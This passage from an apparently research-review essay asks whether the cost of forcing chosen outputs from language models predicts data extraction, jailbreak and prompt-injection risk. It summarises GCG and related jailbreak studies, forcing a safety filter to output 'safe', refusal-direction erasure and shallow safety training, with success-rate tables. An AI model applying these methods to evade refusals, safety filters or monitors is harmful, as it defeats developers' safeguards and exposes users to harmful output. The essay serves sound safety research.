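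The repeated attempts added too little information to have coerced the models into producing the text. Choosing one variation out of 258 adds at most about 8 bits, and choosing one out of 5,179 adds about 12. Both amounts are less than the information in one random LLaMA-2 token. Picking the best of several runs adds a few more bits, and the repeated request to continue contains nothing about the book. Apart from the opening passage, nearly all the matching text must therefore have come from the weights.

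Courts have begun to consider such evidence. In two American cases, judges decided that training a language model can be fair use, with limitations, but noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court found that both the memorized text in a model's weights and the text it outputs can be infringing copies, but the ruling is under appeal. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it also matters how easily a model reproduces a work, for example whether it takes a simple request or a jailbreak.

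### Does forcing cost predict extraction?

Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the models' token probabilities, so they couldn't compute a forcing loss to compare with their results. The number of variations they needed is the closest available measure of difficulty, but it doesn't correspond to the amount of text they recovered. They recovered the most text from a model whose refusal they first had to get past, and less from two models that never refused. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect its refusals more than its memory.

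There is little reason to expect a forcing score based on random targets to predict the extraction of training data, because the score contains no information about which books were in the model's training data or how often they appeared. A connection with the extraction of hidden context is more plausible, because both tasks involve making the model ignore its usual way of replying, but the little evidence available suggests otherwise. Cherepanova and Zou found Vicuna-7B easier to force than LLaMA-2-7B-chat, but in the system-prompt test by Geiping and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna leaked less than the LLaMA model of the same size. The two studies used different model sizes, targets and prompt lengths, so this is only weak evidence against a connection.

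The length of the shortest text prompt that forces a string may be a better way to detect training data. It separated famous quotations from new articles on the same model, whereas the soft-prompt measures failed to separate texts the models had seen from texts they hadn't. Chen and colleagues also suggest that attacks with real tokens may suit audits better because they are weaker. But finding the shortest prompt requires already having the text, so a publisher can use this method to check its own novels, though a thief can't use it to discover unknown phone numbers.

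An open-weight model would allow a direct test. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 3.1 70B (2024) reproduced a whole Harry Potter novel from a short opening. A researcher could find the shortest prompts that force passages from many books, subtract the prompt length needed for comparable passages from brand-new books, and see whether the difference predicts how much of each book the model reproduces from its opening alone. Repeating this across several models, and measuring each model's loss on random targets, would show whether general controllability improves the prediction.

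## Does forcing difficulty track jailbreak risk?

The argument for a link between forcing and jailbreaks goes like this:

1. A harmful answer is a sequence of tokens, like any other output.
2. With enough computation, someone can find an input that forces a given sequence.
3. So if forcing is cheap, harmful answers are cheap.
4. A model can therefore be no safer than it is hard to force.

The first premise is true. The second holds for many ordinary sentences on small open models, but often not for random tokens. The third step fails because the searcher has to write down the answer before the search can start. Someone who wants a model to explain how to forge a prescription can't use that explanation as the target unless they already have it, and then they gain little from making the model repeat it, except perhaps a screenshot that embarrasses the developer.

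The argument does work when the attacker wants the target string itself. An attacker who forces the verdict "safe" from GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (2025), the filter model in *Claudini*, has beaten the filter. The loss on new messages tracked success there, but the loss on the one message used during development was misleading. The three older optimizers reached losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on that message and got at most 48% of new messages past the filter. The two that Claude designed had higher losses, 0.13 and 0.30, but got 80% and 75% of new messages past it.

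It is also tempting to turn the argument around and conclude that a model must be safe if it is hard to force. This fails because a jailbreak can succeed with any harmful answer, in any wording. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write the loss that a jailbreaker would ideally minimise as

−log Σ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all harmful answers y to a request. Forcing uses only one term of this sum. Suppose that after some input, a model gives each of a million harmful wordings a probability of one in ten million. Any single wording then has a loss of 16.1 and will practically never appear, but the model gives one of them 10% of the time.

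Nobody can list all the harmful answers, which is why automated jailbreaks usually force an agreeable opening instead. The probability of a harmful reply is then

P(opening) · P(harmful | opening) + P(no opening) · P(harmful | no opening)

The token-forcing loss measures only P(opening). The other terms can make a jailbreak fail when forcing succeeds, or succeed when forcing fails.

### Exact strings and harmful behaviours in 2023

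Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, tested both kinds of success. One test used harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens and counted an attack as successful only if the model output the exact string. The other used harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry them out, which sometimes took human judgment. Each test had 100 items, and the attack searched over 20 tokens for 500 steps on each item.

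| Model and optimizer | Exact strings | Harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (2023), GCG | 88% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B (2023), AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (2023), GCG | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (2023), AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |

GCG beats AutoPrompt at both forcing strings and eliciting harmful behaviour. The other two optimizers, PEZ and GBDA, forced no strings and elicited harmful behaviour in at most 11% of cases. This supports the claim that optimizers that are good at forcing are also good at jailbreaking. Vicuna is easier to attack than Llama-2 by both measures, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

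The AutoPrompt results show that exact strings can be a misleading test of jailbreak risk. AutoPrompt failed to force the exact string from Vicuna three quarters of the time, but it got the model to attempt nearly every harmful instruction.

GCG's near-identical rates on Llama-2 are probably a coincidence, because the two tests differ in more than the criterion. In the string test, the tokens GCG searched for made up the user's whole message. In the behaviour test, they followed the harmful request, and the target was an opening that agreed to the request and repeated it.

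Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests at once. On Llama-2, this suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests, while suffixes made for one request each succeeded on only 56%. The shared suffix was the better jailbreak even though lowering the loss on 25 openings with one suffix is a harder forcing problem than lowering it on one. This is possibly because a suffix for a single request can lower the loss by spelling out part of the opening, but a shared suffix can't spell out 25 different openings and has to make the model less likely to refuse.

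### Forced openings followed by refusals

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, found that their searches often arrived at prompts that spelled out part of the target, which encouraged the model to repeat it. After these prompts, Llama-2 was especially likely to agree at first and then refuse. In one example, the model repeats the agreeable first line, adds that the request is illegal and declines to help. The loss can therefore be close to zero even when the attack fails. They saw the same kind of reversal in Phi-3 (2024).

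Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) give another example in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B (2024) start its reply with the chosen opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed it harmlessly.

These are single examples, but Zhu and colleagues measured how common such failures are. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B (the last three from 2024) and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. The failed replies were direct refusals, stopped after the opening, or were off-topic, unrealistic or sarcastic. Attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer direct refusals but more of the other failures, so the failure rate stayed above 80% even for the lowest losses.

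The mix of failures differed a lot between models. According to an automated judge, Llama-2 refused 72% of the attacks directly, which suggests that forcing the opening was an obstacle for that model. Gemma-2 refused only 4% directly. It gave unfaithful answers to 68% and incomplete ones to 17%, so its resistance came almost entirely after the opening.

If forcing difficulty protected these models, making forcing easier should have produced more jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues made it easier by lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens, which lowered the final losses. The success rate doubled from 13% to 26% on Llama-2 but hardly changed on the three newer models, where it stayed between 9% and 17%. They also simulated perfect optimization by supplying the opening of the response themselves and letting the model continue from there. Direct refusals disappeared, but the overall success rate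 was not much higher than with GCG.

An optimized suffix can still help an attack once the opening is in place. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than a thousand GCG suffixes made for Gemma-2-2B (2024). It found that when the opening was already in place, most of these suffixes raised the attack success rate more than random suffixes did. So the search seems to affect P(harmful | opening) as a side effect, although the loss doesn't measure it.

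### Jailbreaks that work at a high loss

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) plotted the loss of every suffix that GCG tried for one request to Llama-2-7B-chat. Suffixes with a low loss were more likely to work, but some failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded. When a low-loss suffix failed, most of the remaining loss came from the first token. The model then tended to open with a word like "Sorry" and keep refusing, however probable the rest of the target would have been after the right first word.

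GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss. When Liao and Sun tested all the candidates from the same searches, the share of requests with at least one working suffix rose from 20% to 77%, with an average of about 12,000 working suffixes for each of these requests. Testing so many candidates gives an automated judge many chances to be wrong, but mistakes probably don't explain the whole increase, since in a larger set of 445 requests, the judges accepted no candidate for 127 of them on Llama-2.

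A search can also continue long after the jailbreak works. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loss on the target can stay above zero even for requests the model already answers, so the optimizer keeps working on them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) reports that soft prompts meant to work on new requests succeeded less often when taken from the last step of the search than from earlier steps, probably because they had become too specialised to the requests used in the search.

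The loss therefore gives some information about whether a jailbreak will work, at least when comparing suffixes for the same request and model. It could be used to compare models only if a given loss also meant the same thing on each one, and the choice of opening makes that unlikely.

### When the target changes

For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar report that Llama-3-8B's reply has a 4 × 10⁻⁶ probability of starting with "Here" and an 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ probability of starting with "Sure". The first token's initial loss is therefore 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure". Both words express agreement, and an attacker wouldn't care which one the model uses, but "Sure" is initially 500 million times less likely. When Zhu and colleagues changed "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets for Llama-3-8B, GCG reached lower losses and more of the attacks succeeded.

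Researchers have replaced the fixed opening in several ways. Zhu and colleagues choose openings for each model and request, favouring those that the model is likely to produce and to follow with a full answer. In *Guiding not Forcing* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tell the model in the prompt how to begin and compute the loss only on the first few tokens, so that harmless differences in wording or formatting no longer raise a suffix's loss. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) takes new targets from the model's replies as the search proceeds.

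Geisler and colleagues do without a fixed target. They try to maximise

E[ r(y) ], with y drawn from the model's replies to x

where r(y) is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model that judges how harmful a reply is. If the judge is well calibrated, this is simply the probability of a harmful reply. At each step they generate a few replies and let the judge score them. The search then looks for changes to the suffix that make the harmful replies more likely and the harmless ones less likely.

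All three groups whose results are in the table compared their new objective with a fixed opening. The first number in each cell is the success rate with the fixed opening:

| Experiment | Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) | Llama-3-8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 13% → 24% | 13% → 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 51% → 78% | 32% → 85% |
| Geisler and colleagues | 32% → 56% | 35% → 73% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the groups used different requests, judges and suffix lengths. Within each row, however, the increase is large. The fixed opening also hid a difference between the models. It made Llama-3 look about as resistant as Llama-2 in two of the experiments and more resistant in the third, but with the new objectives Llama-3 is easier to jailbreak in all three. (The 32% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the apparent advantage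 of Llama-3 in that row may have been noise.)

Geisler and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, since they changed GCG's objective but kept its suffix length and number of steps. A possible weakness is that the same judge model guided the search and scored the final replies, so the search could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, although they found no systematic problem in a random sample of replies. In one run on Llama-3-8B, the loss on the fixed opening fell at first but rose again once the most likely reply had become harmful, so the attack scored worse on the forcing measure just as it began to work.

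Against a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful replies, GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 2% of requests, which makes the defence look almost perfect. With the judged objective, it succeeded on 23%. The abstract gives 50%, but only for requests where an attack on the undefended model had worked, and the search started from the harmful replies that attack had produced.

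Thompson and Sklar report even higher success rates, above 93% on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. After forcing the first few tokens, their search tries to make the model imitate a copy of itself that has been retrained to comply. But they also improved the optimizer and allowed longer prompts, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the imitation objective.

Attacks that target a fixed opening can still rank models fairly well. Across the five undefended models that Geisler and colleagues attacked with GCG, the success rates with the two objectives have a rank correlation of 0.9. Vicuna is the easiest to jailbreak and Llama-2 the hardest with both. However, both success rates count harmful replies, so they don't show whether models would rank the same way by how hard it is to force the opening or some random string.

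Even the better success rates may overstate risk. Zhu and colleagues found that common automated judges overestimate success on newer models. On Gemma-2, a judge could give a rate of nearly 40% when their hand labels gave about 10%. They also report that none of the replies in their experiments contained materially harmful information that wasn't already on the internet. Most of these successes therefore show that a model will stop refusing, but give little evidence about what an attacker would learn.

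### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

The attacks described so far all use an optimizer, but many jailbreaks use only ordinary sentences. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied eleven known jailbreak techniques to 264 harmful requests and sent the results to eight open-weight models. The attacker can send only one message and knows nothing about the model's weights. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% without a technique to 18.7% with one. Role-play and ready-made templates were among the most effective techniques.

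If a model answers a plain harmful request, the difficulty of forcing its outputs is irrelevant. The exact percentages are uncertain because Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because the style of a jailbreak triggered refusals.

Fixed techniques also understate what a persistent attacker can do. In a method called PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak attempt, reads the target model's reply and revises the attempt, without any gradients. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on their resistance to PAIR and to a set of jailbreaks called Jailbroken:

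| Model | Jailbroken | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 (2025) | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 (2025) | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 (2025) | 94.9 | 20 |

All five models do well in the first column, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 do badly in the second. Outsiders can't run a gradient-guided search on the closed models, so there is no published forcing loss for them. Even if Gemini 3 were extremely hard to force, the attacks that already succeeded against it would still work.

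The probabilities for Llama-3-8B may explain why ordinary language can be enough to jailbreak a model. Raising the probability that a reply starts with "Here" from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to near certainty means removing about 18 bits of surprise, and the rest of an agreeable opening probably requires removing far fewer after that. A plausible story about a film script might do this. Ten random tokens from Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 contain 170 bits, and nothing in a normal conversation makes them more likely.

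Such jailbreaks show that a model can be hard to force and also unsafe. Forcing difficulty could still correlate with jailbreak risk, because models that are hard to force might also tend to resist role-play and PAIR.

### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have measured forcing difficulty and jailbreak success on the same large set of models and correlated the two. The closest is the comparison of quick tests by Beyer and colleagues, in which the direct question had a rank correlation of 0.94, a soft-prompt attack 0.90, and supplying an agreeable opening 0.79. The soft-prompt attack involves a search, but Beyer and colleagues recorded how often it led to a harmful reply, not the computation or loss needed to produce one.

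*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also compares success rates, and reports that models on which soft-prompt attacks succeed tend to be more vulnerable to attacks through ordinary prompts. The analysis gives more weight to models that had unlearned more thoroughly, so the result may not hold for models without unlearning.

For a few models, the random-target losses from *Claudini* can be compared with the jailbreak rates from Geisler and colleagues. GCG, ADC and Claude's best optimizer all reached lower losses on Llama-3-8B than on Llama-2-7B, and Llama-3-8B was also easier to jailbreak, at 73% against 56% with the judged objective. The same optimizers also reached lower losses on Llama-3-8B than on Gemma-7B (2024), but Gemma 1.1 7B, an updated version of that model, was easier to jailbreak than Llama-3-8B, at 87%. Only one of the two comparisons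 fits the hypothesis, which is about what chance would produce.

A proper test needs many more models. A study needs about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Small samples can be inconclusive even when the correlation looks strong. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success across seven models, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

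The models would also have to be reasonably independent. Beyer and colleagues tested 33, but many were variants of Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, so the effective sample was smaller than 33. Each model would need the same search effort from several optimizers, since how the models rank can depend on the optimizer. The jailbreaks should include role-play and PAIR as well as optimized suffixes. Otherwise, a correlation might only show that GCG works better on some models than on others, whatever the target.

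The test is feasible. The six attacks took Beyer and colleagues about 29 minutes per request on one H100 GPU. Running them on 85 small models with 300 requests each would take roughly 12,000 GPU-hours, plus the forcing runs and some checking of the judges by hand.

For the models that Beyer and colleagues used, a forcing score has little room to improve on asking harmful questions directly. However, they found that direct questions work poorly with fewer than 50 requests, because robust models refuse nearly all of them and so appear equally safe. A loss still distinguishes between models when every attempt fails, so a forcing score might be most useful for models that never answer a plain harmful request.

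## How safety training and refusal change forcing difficulty

Safety training might make every output harder to force, including strings of random tokens, or it might affect only harmful outputs. In the second case, a developer could greatly improve a model's refusals without changing its score on random targets, so even a careful measurement of that score would not show the effect of the training.

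### A comparison that would tell

To find out, a researcher could choose a harmful target and a neutral one that have the same number of tokens and were equally likely before the safety training. The researcher would measure what each target costs to force, before and after the training, and compute

Δ = (H_after − N_after) − (H_before − N_before)

H is the difficulty of forcing the harmful target, and N is the difficulty of forcing the neutral one. Δ is the effect specific to harmful outputs, and N_after − N_before is the effect on outputs in general.

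The numbers in this table are invented. They give the cost in search steps:

| Invented case | Neutral target | Harmful target | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 220 | 20 | 1.1 |
| After training that affects only harmful outputs | 200 | 880 | 680 | 4.4 |
| After training that affects all outputs | 800 | 880 | 80 | 1.1 |

The harmful target takes 880 steps after either kind of training, so measuring that target alone wouldn't distinguish the two kinds. The gap in steps between the targets is also misleading. In the last row, both targets take four times as many steps as before, but the gap grew from 20 to 80 steps, as if the training had affected the harmful target more. Taking logarithms first avoids this problem. With base-2 logarithms, Δ is the number of extra times the step count doubled for the harmful target compared with the other target. It is 2 for the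 first kind of training and 0 for the second. A loss is already a logarithm, so researchers can subtract losses directly.

Harmful and neutral targets should be equally likely under the model before safety training, because the training itself makes harmful text less likely. Matching them on the trained model would pair each harmful sentence with a neutral one that was less likely before training, which would hide part of the training's effect on forcing difficulty.

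Comparing a chat model before and after an extra round of safety training would isolate the effect of that training better than comparing the chat model with its base model, which has only been through pretraining. Developers teach chat models to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a model that follows instructions is better at repeating a string on request. Chat training also narrows what models do on neutral tasks. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that aligned models asked for random numbers prefer "7". Neutral targets could therefore become easier or harder to force for reasons unrelated to safety.

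I found no studies that forced the base and chat versions of one model to produce the same neutral targets, so the evidence on Δ is indirect.

### Toxic sentences under two kinds of prompt

Cherepanova and Zou came fairly close to such a test, because one of their four sets of targets contained toxic sentences, such as threats and insults. For every model, these were the easiest targets to force. LLaMA-2-7B-chat (2023) reproduced 55% of the toxic sentences, 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the email sentences. Vicuna-7B (2023) reproduced 81% of the toxic sentences and 66% of the Wikipedia ones. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training may not work on gibberish prompts.

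These rates are weak evidence for that. The models already assigned the toxic and Wikipedia sentences the highest probability before any forcing, and sets of more probable sentences tended to be easier to force. Cherepanova and Zou also didn't test base models, so toxic sentences may have been even easier to force before the safety training.

Another of their results is more informative. They also measured the loss on each target after a plain request to repeat it. Both kinds of prompt have the same targets, so differences in length and likelihood matter less when we compare the two. These are the average losses per token:

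| Model (2023) | Plain request, Wikipedia | Plain request, toxic | Optimized prompt, Wikipedia | Optimized prompt, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 1.90 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 1.57 | 2.19 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

On all four models, the toxic sentences have a higher loss than the Wikipedia sentences after a plain request, but a lower loss after an optimized prompt. The extra loss after a plain request is about 0.6 on the LLaMA-2 models, which Meta tuned heavily for safety, and less than 0.2 on the Vicuna models. We would expect this if safety training makes a model less likely to repeat toxic text after a request in plain English, but has little effect when the prompt is optimized gibberish.

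The averages for optimized prompts may include only successful prompts. That probably doesn't explain the toxic sentences' lower loss. More of the toxic searches succeeded, so the Wikipedia averages would leave out more of the hard cases.

Training against specific content can make that content harder to force, even with gibberish prompts. Cherepanova and Zou wrote 60 sentences with facts from the Harry Potter books. GCG forced 66% of them on LLaMA-2-7B, but 36% on a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books. The fine-tuning had also made the sentences less likely without any prompt, which might account for the whole drop. Cherepanova and Zou didn't test unrelated sentences on the fine-tuned model, so we don't know whether those became harder to force as well.

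### A direction for refusal

Research on models' internals suggests that refusal is a fairly narrow mechanism. If it depended on much of what a model computes, safety training would probably change how hard it is to force most outputs.

At each layer, a language model represents every position in the text as a vector of activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. They tested 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B (2024) refused a request for three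 health benefits of yoga, answering that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Erasing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points on the five models in the paper's main comparison. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by up to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

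With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) complied with 80% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 23% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B (2023) complied with 75% without a system prompt and 79% with one. Something other than the removed direction therefore seems to help Llama-2 refuse when its instructions mention safety.

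Later studies also complicate the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. This may resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention. They found that an optimized suffix strongly suppressed their refusal direction, but earlier researchers had found that such suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The findings could both be right if one group measured refusal and the other measured harmfulness.

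*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policies were more similar to one another than to those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a shared core of refusal features, with additional features for each category that affect the style of the refusal.

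The format of the answer also seems to matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring Qwen3-8B (2025) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024) to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with a letter suppresses refusal. A single letter is about as neutral as an output can be, even when the question is about something hazardous.

### How optimized suffixes get past refusal

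Arditi and colleagues studied how one optimized suffix affects the internal activity of Qwen 1.8B Chat (2023). For 128 harmful instructions that the model refused, they measured how strongly the refusal direction appeared just before the reply. It remained strong with a random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimized one. The parts of the model that contribute most to this direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but the optimized suffix shifted their attention to itself.

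This result came from a single suffix on a small model, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found a similar pattern with many GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B (2024). The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and prevented the last few tokens of the chat template, which come just before the reply, from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking this attention still stopped most of the jailbreaks for most suffixes when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves, so the jailbreaks didn't fail only because the model no longer began by agreeing.

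GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last template token as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful instruction's contribution nearly vanished. The suffixes that worked on the most requests dominated the template most strongly.

A jailbreak suffix therefore has to make the target likely and also stop the harmful instruction from triggering a refusal. *Claudini*'s random-target test has no such instruction, so its suffixes only have to make the target likely. Forcing random strings and jailbreaking may still overlap in difficulty, because any suffix can influence the reply only by influencing those last positions. If suffixes have an unusually strong influence there in a particular model, both might be easy, whatever its safety training.

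The same researchers at least halved the success of GCG jailbreaks by weakening the suffix's dominance, with little loss of usefulness. This defence acts on the mechanism that suffixes use rather than on refusal itself, so it is more likely than refusal training to make neutral targets harder to force as well, though they didn't test this.

### Safety training on the first few tokens

Safety training also seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of the output. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024). They gave both versions of each model 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position in the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

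The first few tokens of a reply can account for much of the difference in safety between a chat model and its base model. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat began 96% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording, when they started its reply with a short refusal. When they started the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful reply 42% of the time.

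They think the usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful continuations, so further training has few to penalise.

For token forcing, this would mean that safety training adds a roughly fixed amount to the total loss of a harmful answer, whatever its length. Suppose it adds 12, all on the opening tokens. The average loss per token then rises by 1.2 for a ten-token target but only 0.3 for a forty-token one, so the same training would look four times weaker on the longer target. Anyone who measures Δ should therefore compare targets of the same length and report the loss at each position, since an average can hide the effect.

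Two later studies suggest that describing safety training as "a few tokens deep" is too simple. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer in three models. Training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as the standard method did. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with staged training. The standard method therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement, but even it had some effect well into the answer.

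*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal was hard to read from the answer's own tokens but became clear when the researchers inserted the template marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the effect of safety training on behaviour may be shallow, in that a model can continue a harmful answer even though it still has the information it would need to stop.

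Qi and colleagues also tried to make the training deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, mixed with ordinary refusals and harmless conversations. These are the shares of harmful replies before and after:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
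| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model became much safer against these attacks, but we can't tell whether its outputs became harder to force. Qi and colleagues reported how often GCG led to a harmful reply, but not how often it forced the agreeable opening. GCG may have forced the opening as easily as before, with the model then refusing, as some models do after a forced opening. Or the extra refusals in the training data may have made the opening less likely too. If the first explanation is right, a developer can make harmful replies less likely without making an opening harder to force.

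Forcing a complete harmful answer should have become harder in either case. The training made the model's probabilities differ more from the base model's on the later tokens of harmful answers, presumably because refusals became more likely there.

### What random targets probably miss

If refusal is narrow, the difficulty of forcing random targets should be a poor measure of it. A random string contains nothing harmful, and the optimizer can choose a harmless input too. The input matters because its wording can trigger refusal. When Geiping and colleagues optimized strings to make LLaMA-2-7b-chat (2023) refuse whatever came before them, the resulting strings were full of words about bombs, guns and murder. There is no reason for a search for a random target to include such words.

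Geiping and colleagues anticipated a similar objection to their random-digit test, that it works only because digits are harmless and safety training never covered them. They responded by forcing the same model to print an obscenity, and some strings of 8 or 16 tokens succeeded every time. Safety training therefore doesn't prevent such outputs, but the result doesn't show that obscenities are as easy to force as neutral text, because a two-word obscenity is a much shorter target than 15 digits.

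Random targets might also involve refusal. According to Cherepanova and Zou, chat models usually respond to a string of random tokens with a kind of refusal, saying that the question makes no sense. A search for a random target often starts from such a string, so it has to overcome this response first. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that refusals of unclear requests share features with safety refusals. Safety training could therefore make random targets slightly harder to force, probably in the first token or two.

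A harmful target should be harder to force when the prompt also contains a harmful request, because the optimizer has to suppress the refusal that the request triggers. When the optimized tokens are the whole message, as in the experiments by Cherepanova and Zou, the optimizer can avoid triggering a refusal. Δ should therefore be larger with a request than without one, and measuring only one case could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

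Testing these predictions for neutral targets would take fairly little compute. A researcher could force the same random targets on four versions of Llama-2-7B (2023): the base model, the chat model, the chat model with the refusal direction erased, and the version with deeper training by Qi and colleagues. All four use the same vocabulary, so their losses are comparable. If refusal doesn't affect how hard random targets are to force, the last three should have nearly the same loss, even though their resistance to harmful requests differs enormously. The base model may differ from them for other reasons, such as the chat template and because it follows instructions less well.

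*Claudini* reports a standard deviation of 1.3 across targets for GCG on Llama-2-7B. With that much variation, about 106 targets per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in the average loss per token. At 10¹⁷ operations per search, the experiment would take roughly 120 hours on one A100 GPU running at a third of its peak speed. Repeating it with a few other optimizers would still be feasible.

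### Training against attacks

Some developers train models directly on attacks, which is called adversarial training. This seems more likely than ordinary refusal training to make outputs harder to force in general, since the model learns to ignore the kinds of input that attackers use. But the measured difficulty could also rise because of hidden gradients, where the training leaves many working inputs in place but makes the gradient less useful for finding them. A gradient-guided optimizer may then fail where a different search method would succeed, making the model look more robust than it is.

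In the prompt injection tests in *Claudini*, the best older optimizer sometimes failed against Meta-SecAlign-70B (2025), but the best new ones always succeeded. The older optimizer's failures were therefore shortcomings of its search, not an effect of the training. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two best new optimizers succeeded on 92% and 84% of the test instructions. The new optimizers follow gradients, so the training can't have made the gradients useless, at least for the single word the attack had to force.

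We still can't tell whether the training made the attacks need more computation, because *Claudini* doesn't report how the same attacks perform on Llama-3.3-70B (2024), the model that Meta-SecAlign-70B builds on. They might have succeeded there with a tenth of the computation. It also doesn't report losses on random targets for Meta-SecAlign, so there is no evidence on whether training against injected instructions makes unrelated outputs harder to force.

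Running the random-target test on both models would fill this gap. If the loss were higher on Meta-SecAlign, the researcher would need to rule out hidden gradients as the cause. One check is to take suffixes that work on the original model and try them on the trained one. If many still work but a new search can't find any, the training has mostly obstructed the search. Another check is to repeat the search without gradients, with the same number of candidates for each model. If the two models then look equally hard to force, the gradients probably caused the difference. If suffixes from the original model stop working and searches without gradients also do worse on the trained model, it is more plausible that the training made outputs harder to force.

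## Does forcing difficulty track prompt injection risk?

Unlike most jailbreakers, someone who hides instructions in a web page or an email often knows exactly what they want the model to write. Forcing difficulty should therefore track prompt injection risk more closely than jailbreak risk.

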